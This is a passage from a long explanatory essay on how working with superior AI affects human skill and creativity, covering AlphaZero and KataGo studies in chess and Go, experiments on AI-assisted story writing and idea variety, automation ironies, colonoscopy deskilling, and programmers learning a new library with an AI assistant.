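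2. Testing whether another program could learn it: they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the pattern. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
3. Testing whether it was new: they kept a pattern only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

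The grandmasters, who included former and current world champions, first solved puzzles based on these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the method doesn't produce descriptions in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
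| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, where a black pawn could drive it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently wasted move provokes a pawn advance that weakens the black king's defences. In one line, White can then give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not advanced. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing it. He solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

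Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group who studied unrelated puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from a general readiness to look for strange moves. But the scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

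The result is decent evidence that machine ideas in chess are not inherently beyond human understanding. But we can't infer from it how many of them people could learn, because the researchers kept only ideas that another program had already learned. The pupils were also among the strongest players alive, so fewer people could learn from the machine in this way if fewer reached that level.

### A flaw that beginners can see

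Tony Wang and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that a program can beat everyone without having grasped the game, although people who learn from such a program naturally assume that it has. They trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. A stronger version of this attacker later won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo.

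The attacker does not play Go well. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save the stones. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs. Beginners can easily learn to defend against the trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and all of them failed.

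KataGo's developer had already added positions with such rings to its training, and KataGo then reliably beat the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo took 65,536 search steps before each move, although 64 steps are enough for superhuman play. Another attacker exploited a different weakness and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version by getting it to give away two stones needlessly. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched for longer.

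Next, the researchers had an attacker and a defender take turns improving for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games at 512 search steps. Finally, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and it was also vulnerable to the rings. They suspect the weakness comes from the training method, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet the situations that would expose its mistake.

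To a person, the successful attacks look much alike and are about equally easy to stop. Someone who understands why one ring is in danger can see the same danger in a ring of another size. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen but went on losing to slightly different ones. This weakness had not shown up in its long winning record, which, like the first tests of Thompson's tone detector, covered only ordinary conditions. An opponent who is trying to play well has little reason to build such a position.

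The discovery also complicates the idea that human skill keeps machines in check, because Wang and colleagues found the flaw by having another program search for it. Human skill came in afterwards, when a person worked out what the attacking program was doing and repeated it. Understanding the flaw has not been enough to fix it. People can avoid relying on KataGo in positions with rings, but they can't be sure which other positions it misjudges.

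### Lee Sedol and his successors

Lee retired in 2019, convinced that people could no longer compete with computers at Go. "Losing to AI, in a sense, meant my entire world was collapsing," he told the New York Times in an interview that appears in The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024). He had seen Go as an art form and an extension of his personality, according to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling*. In 2020, he said AlphaGo had influenced his decision to retire.

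The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports a 2024 interview in which Lee said that learning Go from AI feels like looking at the answer sheet. He was describing a loss for someone who enjoyed finding the answers, even if seeing them makes him a stronger player, and was not complaining that people had become worse at Go. Among Go professionals, the quality of play rose while at least one great player lost his reason to go on, so skill and self-image did not decline together, contrary to the usual worry.

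Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion, reacted differently. He said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style" and that it had been "a great ride". Carlsen had grown up with chess programs that were already stronger than any person, so he had never thought of himself as better than the machines, while Lee had believed he was better until he was 33. The shock may be greatest for the generation that sees machines overtake people, though we can't infer how professionals in general feel from a few champions.

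Ten years after the match, Lee's tone had changed. In March 2026, he returned to the hotel where he had lost and demonstrated a Go program for an AI start-up. He said people were moving from competition with AI to "an era of collaboration" and that AI could make Go easier to take up, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. In April, he met DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, again and received a plaque of appreciation at a Google event, according to The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026). He was unlikely to complain about AI on either occasion.

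In July, speaking to business leaders, Lee was more mixed. Jo (2026), in *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*, quotes him as saying that "conviction, philosophy and narrative are things only humans have". Years before the match, when people widely believed that computers could not master Go, he had praised it as far subtler than chess. He now thinks people are special for something other than skill at a difficult game. His self-image seems to have recovered by shifting to qualities that machines do not yet have, which could leave it open to another shock.

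### Playing and producing

More people play Go than ever, and Beheim calls the programs a boon, because Lee's defeat made the game famous and the programs are excellent teachers. But Go's success may be poor evidence about other kinds of work, since people value human play for itself. Spectators want to know which of two people will win, even if a machine could beat both. A company that needs an amplifier has no reason to prefer a human design if a machine's is better and cheaper.

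The objection is largely right about demand, and it also matters for skill. Tournament rules forbid players to consult a program during a game. Professionals can let a machine find new moves while they study, but they have to remember, adapt and judge those moves unaided when they play, so they still have good reason to practise. Most workplaces have no such rule, and someone who uses AI to make a diagnosis or write code can usually use it all day. The Go studies show that people can improve by learning from a superior machine when they must later perform without it, but they don't cover people who never have to work unaided.

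People who value an activity for itself can still lose some of what they enjoy about it. Beheim points out that Go programs recommend moves solely to win, without regard for elegance or excitement. He compares this with professional basketball and baseball, where data analysis improved performance but made the games less varied and less entertaining. Players who want to win will follow such advice even if they and their audience would have preferred a different style of play.

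Many activities fall between Go and amplifier design. Some readers of a short story only want it to be good, while others care that a person wrote it. The same reader may feel differently about a novel and a greeting card.

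## Writing stories and producing ideas with AI

Short stories have no clear measure of success like winning a game of Go, so researchers who study how AI affects writing and ideas have to choose what to measure, and their findings depend heavily on that choice. Some compare the quality of what people produce with and without AI. Others compare whole collections of work to see whether the pieces become more alike. A few take the AI away and test whether people have become less inventive. Public discussion often treats these as one question, although AI could improve people's stories, make the stories more alike, and still leave the writers as inventive as before once it is taken away. Only the third kind of study directly tests the claim that delegating invention weakens skill.

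### Better stories, especially from weaker writers

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people in Britain each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone. A second could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. The writers could not change the request sent to GPT-4 or copy and paste its reply. Nearly nine in ten of those who could ask for ideas asked for at least one.

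Another 600 people rated the stories on nine-point scales without being told beforehand that some writers had used AI. They rated novelty by how novel, original and rare a story was, and usefulness by whether it suited its readers and could become a book that a publisher would accept.

| Compared with people writing alone | One idea on offer | Up to five ideas on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
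| Usefulness | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (scale of 0 to 100) | 0.87 points higher | 0.72 points higher |

Before writing, participants took a quick test of inventiveness by listing ten words as different from each other as possible. For low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, and raters found the stories up to 26.6% better written. This brought them level with high scorers, who gained almost nothing from AI. The ideas seem to have supplied something weaker writers lacked, without taking anyone beyond what the best writers in the sample could do alone.

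Later reviews support a modest gain in creativity with AI, though not specifically for stories. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 21 comparisons with 2,798 participants and found that people with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 61% of those without it. Laypeople gained more (0.65), while participants from universities and business showed no measurable gain. There was no clear gain in creative writing either (0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.41 to 0.51). *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a larger review of 44 studies, also reports that people with AI did significantly better overall.

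### How to measure whether texts are alike

To compare what texts are about, researchers usually have a program turn each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. We can picture each list as an arrow and measure the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, we multiply the two lists number by number and add the results. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and arrows at right angles have a similarity of 0.

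Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, which measure how much a story is about treasure and how much it is about a storm. Ann writes about treasure, Ben about a storm, and Cara about both. Then an AI gives all three the same idea about a treasure map. This adds 2 to each story's treasure number, and readers like each story better.

| Writer | Story written alone | Rating | Story written with the AI's idea | Rating |
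|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 0) | 5 | (3, 0) | 6 |
| Ben | (0, 1) | 4 | (2, 1) | 6 |
| Cara | (1, 1) | 6 | (3, 1) | 7 |

Ann's and Ben's original stories have a similarity of 0. With the AI's idea, their similarity is (3 × 2 + 0 × 1) / (3 × √5), or about 0.89. The average over all three pairs rises from 0.47 to 0.94. Every writer gets a better rating, and a reader who sees only one story can't notice that the collection has lost variety.

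The real shift was much smaller. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story was to the average embedding of the others in its group. Access to AI raised this score by 0.87 points, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among unaided writers. Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas than stories by unaided writers, so the writers probably converged because they stayed close to the suggestions. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer does better by using AI, but readers get less variety if all writers use it.

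### How much variety people lose

Holzner and colleagues estimated that AI reduces the variety of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33), but they had only six comparisons from four studies. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) had 61 effect sizes from 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.33, just below the earlier confidence interval. This lower estimate is probably closer to the truth because it rests on far more data.

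The ideas of people using AI converged most on defined problems, such as improving public transport, and less in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip, according to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026). De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small convergence in essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, though few studies have looked outside the laboratory.

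People may converge partly because different AI systems produce similar ideas. Dolan describes an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who gave the same verbal tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did. Using different chatbots would therefore not be enough to restore the lost variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than people's in all five datasets it covers, but the difference ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

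Texts can also become more alike in one respect and less alike in another. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared programs submitted to Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The code became more alike in its literal wording, but he found no sign that contestants' ways of solving the problems had converged. University admissions essays may have changed in the opposite way. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* covers 372,793 cases at four American universities and reports that vocabulary became more varied after ChatGPT came out. Its explanation is that varied words can hide ideas that are growing more alike.

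Embedding scores may also depend on text length, as the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) indicates. Doshi and Hauser's results are less exposed to this problem than most because all their writers had to produce eight sentences.

Some of the convergence comes from how researchers set up the AI and what they reward people for. Doshi and Hauser's program sent GPT-4 the same one-line request for every writer given the same topic. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* describes an extension of their experiment in which the AI took on ten personas and produced 300 plots. Writers who used these plots could keep their stories varied. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people rewarded for originality produced a more diverse body of writing with AI than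 people rewarded only for quality.

A loss of variety matters for invention, although it is different from a loss of skill and is not one of the four steps in the worry. A company looking for one excellent product idea is better off with a hundred different proposals than with a hundred versions of one good proposal.

### What happens when the AI is gone

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people worked first with AI and then without it. In one, 460 people had two minutes each to think of unusual uses for three everyday objects, such as a shoe or a bottle. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and some got no help. After playing the computer game Snake for a minute, everyone tried a new object without help.

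In the other experiment, 640 people had to find a word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". The AI gave either its answer or a set of related words as hints, and afterwards everyone solved two problems alone.

People who had received coaching from the AI did significantly worse alone than people who had never had help. Those who had received strategies came up with less original and less varied ideas, and those who had received hints solved 10.6 percentage points fewer problems (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). People who had received ready-made ideas or answers did not do significantly worse alone than people who had never had help.

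The coached groups did worst, even though they still had to find the answers themselves. If delegation weakens skill, we would expect the people who delegated most to lose most. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the coached people may have become tired, since the coaching took more effort to read and apply, or that they came to depend on it. The strategies may also have stuck in their minds. Their ideas for the new object tended to resemble their own earlier ideas more than other participants' did, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

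The experiment with everyday objects is also a weak test of delegation, because people did not delegate much. On a scale of 1 to 5, a scoring program rated the AI's ideas almost half a point higher than the ideas of the people who saw them. Yet these people submitted fewer ideas than the AI had shown them and apparently preferred their own. Each experiment lasted ten to twelve minutes, so it could hardly show a decline in an ability that adults had built up over decades.

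Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed people for longer, through a seven-day laboratory experiment and a survey 30 days later. They found that people lost the creative boost from ChatGPT when they stopped using it, but their ideas remained more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of lasting convergence in the few studies that gave people new tasks after they had used AI, but they call this evidence preliminary. The return to the starting point means that people had not learned to produce better ideas by themselves, though it is not deskilling.

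The most publicized study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) by Nataliya Kosmyna and her colleagues at MIT, measured brain activity. Chayka (2025), in *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts*, describes how they divided students into three groups to write essays while wearing headsets with electrodes. One group could use only their own brains, another could use Google Search, and the third could use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly activity in different parts of the brain is linked.

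Kosmyna's team started with 54 people, but only 18 took part in the final session, in which they switched methods. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and they showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had been writing unaided. Many news reports presented this as evidence that ChatGPT does lasting damage. Critics objected to the small sample and to how the researchers analysed and reported the brain recordings, and the paper had not been peer reviewed when it made the news.

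The comparison would be hard to interpret even with more participants. By the final session, the unaided writers had written essays without help in three earlier sessions, and the former ChatGPT users in none. The groups' brain activity may have differed because of this gap in practice, and the difference might have disappeared after a few more essays. Weaker connectivity also does not imply worse writing, since a brain may do less work because a task has become easier.

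### Creative confidence and the sense of authorship

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, readers preferred the stories that people had written with access to AI ideas, but those writers rated their own stories about as novel and useful as unaided writers rated theirs. Using AI for an hour or less evidently doesn't have to make people feel more or less capable.

Before and after each experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked participants what share of people they thought they were more creative than. On average, these estimates fell in every group, including those without AI, so a difficult test may be enough to lower people's confidence. But in the word experiment, they fell more than twice as far among people who had received hints as among those who had worked alone. The people with hints also did worse on the test. Nobody told them their results, but they may have sensed that they were doing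 badly, in which case their lower confidence was a fair judgment of their performance.

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. *Can Generative AI influence creativity?*, a review of 12 experiments with students, reports a moderately strong effect of AI in studies where students rated their own creativity. These ratings may reflect how students felt more than what they could do. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, people were generally poor judges of their own stories.

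The sense of authorship is more clearly at risk. In Kosmyna's study, people who wrote with ChatGPT felt the least ownership of their essays, and unaided writers felt the most. People also feel less creative ownership of writing they have polished with a chatbot, according to *AI is making us think and write more alike*, a summary of an opinion paper by University of Southern California researchers. When Doshi and Hauser told their raters which writers had received AI ideas, the raters also reduced those writers' claim to ownership by at least 25%. Most raters still thought that writing a story this way was ethical and a "creative act".

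It probably matters how much of the work people hand over to AI. Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig, in *Disembodied creativity in generative AI*, distinguish being inspired by AI from creating with it. Someone who asks for a theme and then paints the picture herself is using an instrument, and the picture is hers. Someone who describes a chapter and lets the AI write it is more like a busy politician who gives a ghostwriter the highlights of his life. Doshi and Hauser's writers all had to write the stories themselves, so they were only inspired by AI, but readers still thought this weakened their claim to authorship.

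### Judging creativity by its output

Wefing (2024), in *The threat of AI*, argues that AI could harm human creativity by changing how people think of it. When machines write poems and compose music, people start to see creativity as a kind of computation that brains and computers both carry out. They then compare the two by measures such as cost, speed and sales. People who do badly in this comparison lose confidence, come to see the struggles of creative work as personal failings, and create less. Wefing thinks this view of creativity could be harmful even if it is correct, because it distracts people from the experiences and feelings that human works express.

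People judged creativity by its results long before AI. Patent examiners do so, and so does anyone who applies Boden's definition. People also often keep doing things that machines do better, such as running.

Seeing the brain as a computer is also a weak reason to compare people with machines by output alone. A woman may believe that her brother's brain is a computer and still prefer his clumsy birthday poem to a chatbot's polished one. Doshi and Hauser's raters did not judge by output alone either, because learning that a writer had used AI changed their views on authorship, although the story's text was the same.

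Whether people do worse than AI depends on the task and the date. *Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation* pooled 17 experiments published up to January 2025 and found only a small, statistically non-significant advantage for AI. In Holzner and colleagues' review, AI was better than people at thinking of uses for objects, but people were clearly better at creative writing. These experiments mostly tested models that are now years old, so people's lead in writing may have shrunk or disappeared. Wefing's argument shouldn't depend on that lead.

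His argument is strongest for people who sell creative work. An illustrator may value the experience behind her drawings, but if her client only wants a cheap picture for a brochure, she also has to judge them by quality and price. Lee Sedol's retirement also fits the pattern Wefing describes, but Magnus Carlsen's enthusiasm for AlphaZero does not. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to follow people for several years instead of collecting a single rating at the end of a short experiment. They would ask what people think creativity is and how much they create, and check whether the answers change as they use AI.

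### Which uses seem harmful, and what this means for careers

The most clearly harmful use of AI is starting from a suggestion that many other people also receive. This reduces variety even if everyone writes their own text, so using AI only for inspiration does not prevent the loss. The loss seems to be smaller when the suggestions differ from person to person or when people have a reason to be original. The evidence that any particular use harms people's ability to create without AI is much weaker. In Kumar's experiments, glancing at a few ready-made ideas did no measurable harm to this ability, but coaching did. This gives designers reason to be cautious about assuming that an AI tutor is good for creativity because it withholds the answer.

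Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig expect the most damage when AI makes the whole work. They argue that artists and designers learn by going back and forth between an intention, the hand and the material, and that much of what they learn this way cannot be put into words. People who only write prompts miss this practice and may remain novices. This is plausible, particularly for drawing, but the experiments in which people wrote eight sentences or listed uses for a shoe did not test it.

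Most participants in these experiments were strangers to each other who had signed up online for a small payment. Doshi and Hauser offered no reward for a good story, and their writers could not revise an idea in conversation with the AI. A professional novelist may spend years on a book, discard most of what an AI suggests, and have an editor who notices an unoriginal plot. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly criticizes existing studies of variety for covering only a few fixed combinations of tasks, AI systems and users.

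Findings about variety probably apply to working life better than findings about skill. Convergence appears as soon as many people consult similar systems, and published work already shows some signs of it, though writers may correct it once they notice that their plots resemble other people's. Skill changes slowly, and people who learned to write before they used AI can fall back on what they learned. Someone who has written stories with AI since the age of twelve may never have had the unaided ability that these experiments measure.

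## Skill loss among doctors and programmers who use AI

Engineers faced the problem of fading skill long before people began writing with AI, in chemical plants and power stations where computers ran the process and people stayed on in case something went wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why those people might be unable to help when something did go wrong.

### The operator in reserve

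Bainbridge starts with designers who consider human operators unreliable and try to get rid of them. These designers automate whatever they can and leave operators with the rest, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Someone who has spent years watching a machine may have become inexperienced again, and when he steps in he can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from his own clumsy correction. He also needs more skill than usual, because he steps in only when something is wrong.

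An operator's knowledge of the process also fades without use. Bainbridge argued that people develop such knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons can't replace practice. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

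Even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Plants therefore need alarms, and somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. An attentive operator still has a contradictory job, because the company installed the computer to make better decisions than he does and now wants him to judge whether they are right. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), discussing Bainbridge's paper, says that unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what they were looking at or for.

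Bainbridge also wrote about self-image. She knew of a plant where operators would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. She wrote that skill gives workers much of their status, and that those who only monitor a machine may insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status the job no longer justifies.

Her remedies were modest. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The machine should shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight can't do that. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because they rarely need help and their operators therefore get the least practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, a later article that borrows her title, Strauch credits her with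 predicting problems that later caused accidents.

Bainbridge wrote about control, not invention, but she linked the weakening of skill to loss of control, a connection missing from Wiener's version of the worry. Her mechanism is plausible, and researchers can now test part of it on people who work with AI.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyse the video and mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

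Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. After that, the system was switched on or off by date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The researchers compared about three months before the introduction with about three months after it, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system was in place.

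| | Before AI | After its introduction, AI off | After its introduction, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to the marks on the screen become less focused without them. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI.

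The last column does not fit this explanation well. AI normally raises detection. It did so for doctors of all skill levels in a study of more than 334,000 American colonoscopies, according to the news report *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026). If the Polish doctors had only lost some unaided skill, we would expect them to find at least as many adenomas with AI as they used to find alone. They found fewer, although that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps their work had deteriorated even with AI, or perhaps the later patients were less likely to have adenomas.

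The fall in adenoma detection may reflect a change in the patients. On 1 January 2022, Poland temporarily suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The heavier workload may also have made doctors hurry, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no data on how long each inspection took. However, the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, and this would tend to raise the detection rate.

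The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The rate fell most at the centres where it had started highest, as would happen if those centres had just had a few lucky months. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

The journal printed several letters about the study, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In a reply on the same pages, the researchers wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed trials to find out whether the effect was real.

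### Later studies in Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a replication is a study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

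| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before, though the results for the experienced doctors are consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it by the final phase.

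A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, covers a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination units. For three years, doctors there examined patients both with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others. In 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this robust evidence but notes that it comes from a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI system. *Reply to Henry and East*, by Okumura's group, is more cautious and says that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, patients and methods to support a definite conclusion.

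These results make a large and lasting loss among experienced doctors unlikely, though the researchers could have missed a small or short-lived one. We know less about beginners. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had about 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, but the group found polyps about as often as at the start, after adjustment for which doctor did each examination. They may have reached their natural level, or AI may have kept them from improving. We can't tell which, because the study had no group of beginners who never used AI. The sample was also small, since three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

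### Programmers learning a new library

A beginner who stops improving is failing to acquire a skill, not losing one. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested for this directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by giving programmers something new to learn. Both worked with Anthropic, which sells AI for writing code, so the result was not in the company's obvious commercial interest.

The researchers recruited 52 people who wrote code in Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a program that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and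 write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference. The text of Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, but its chart shows about 50% and 65%, which fits the difference in points better. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

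The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out what is wrong with faulty code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, so they probably learned from them. This matters because people need debugging skills to check code that a machine has written, as staff at AI companies now do.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Way of using AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
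|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Left all the coding to AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

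The seven who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as the average person without AI, and were no slower. They ran into many errors and resolved them on their own. Those who repeatedly had AI fix their code were the slowest and learned the least.

These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn and might have scored well anyway. Kumar and colleagues randomly assigned the kind of help in their creativity experiments, and people who got coaching did worse afterwards than people who got no help. The results may differ because an explanation of Trio contains the facts needed for the quiz, while thinking up uses for a shoe requires little factual knowledge.

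The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the whole session took about an hour. We don't know whether the gap would last, or whether it would matter to programmers who could look Trio up again. But the experiment shows that even people experienced in the field can learn less from a task when they complete it with AI. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with assistants that write code without waiting for questions, because the time people spend working out what to ask may help them understand the task.

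Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of elite skill formation, reports that newer cohorts of users practise differently from older ones, in a style consistent with help from AI. The change came from new people arriving rather than from established users changing their habits. We would expect this pattern if AI mainly affects how people learn, but the study does not establish that AI caused it.

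### Why never learning may matter more for invention

A doctor who has become worse at spotting disease can compare her performance with her own past results, and some practice may restore her skill. A programmer who never learned to debug has no earlier results that he or his employer could use for comparison. The gap shows up only when researchers compare him with someone who learned without AI, and such people will become harder to find.

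Inventors depend on this kind of learning because they have to notice when something doesn't fit and know enough to pursue it. Adrian Thompson, for example, knew to test his evolved circuit at other temperatures. Beginners usually gain this knowledge by working on problems that others have already solved. Machines are best at those problems, so beginners can easily delegate them. Mathematicians have begun to worry about their students for this reason.

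The damage may also take a generation to appear. While people who trained without AI are still at work, they can catch the machine's mistakes and teach others to do so, and a company may conclude that it is losing nothing. When they retire, the company loses both the skill and the people who could teach it. Bainbridge made this point about later generations of operators, and it also applies to people who are supposed to come up with something new.

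Nobody in these studies was inventing anything. Spotting a polyp means recognising something already known, and the quiz tested knowledge of an existing library, Trio. A programmer who never masters Trio may spend the time designing a better program. The young Go players showed that learning alongside a superior machine doesn't have to stunt anyone, although they still had to play their tournament games without it.

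### When losing some skill is worth it

Suppose, for illustration, that a machine gets 2% of cases wrong and a person working without it gets 10% wrong. Suppose also that a practised person who checks the machine's work catches 90% of its errors, and an unpractised one catches 60%. The practised checker then leaves 0.2% of cases wrong (2% × 0.1), and the unpractised checker leaves 0.8% wrong (2% × 0.4).

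| Who does the work | Errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 1,000 |
| Machine alone | 200 |
| Machine with unpractised checker | 80 |
| Machine with practised checker | 20 |

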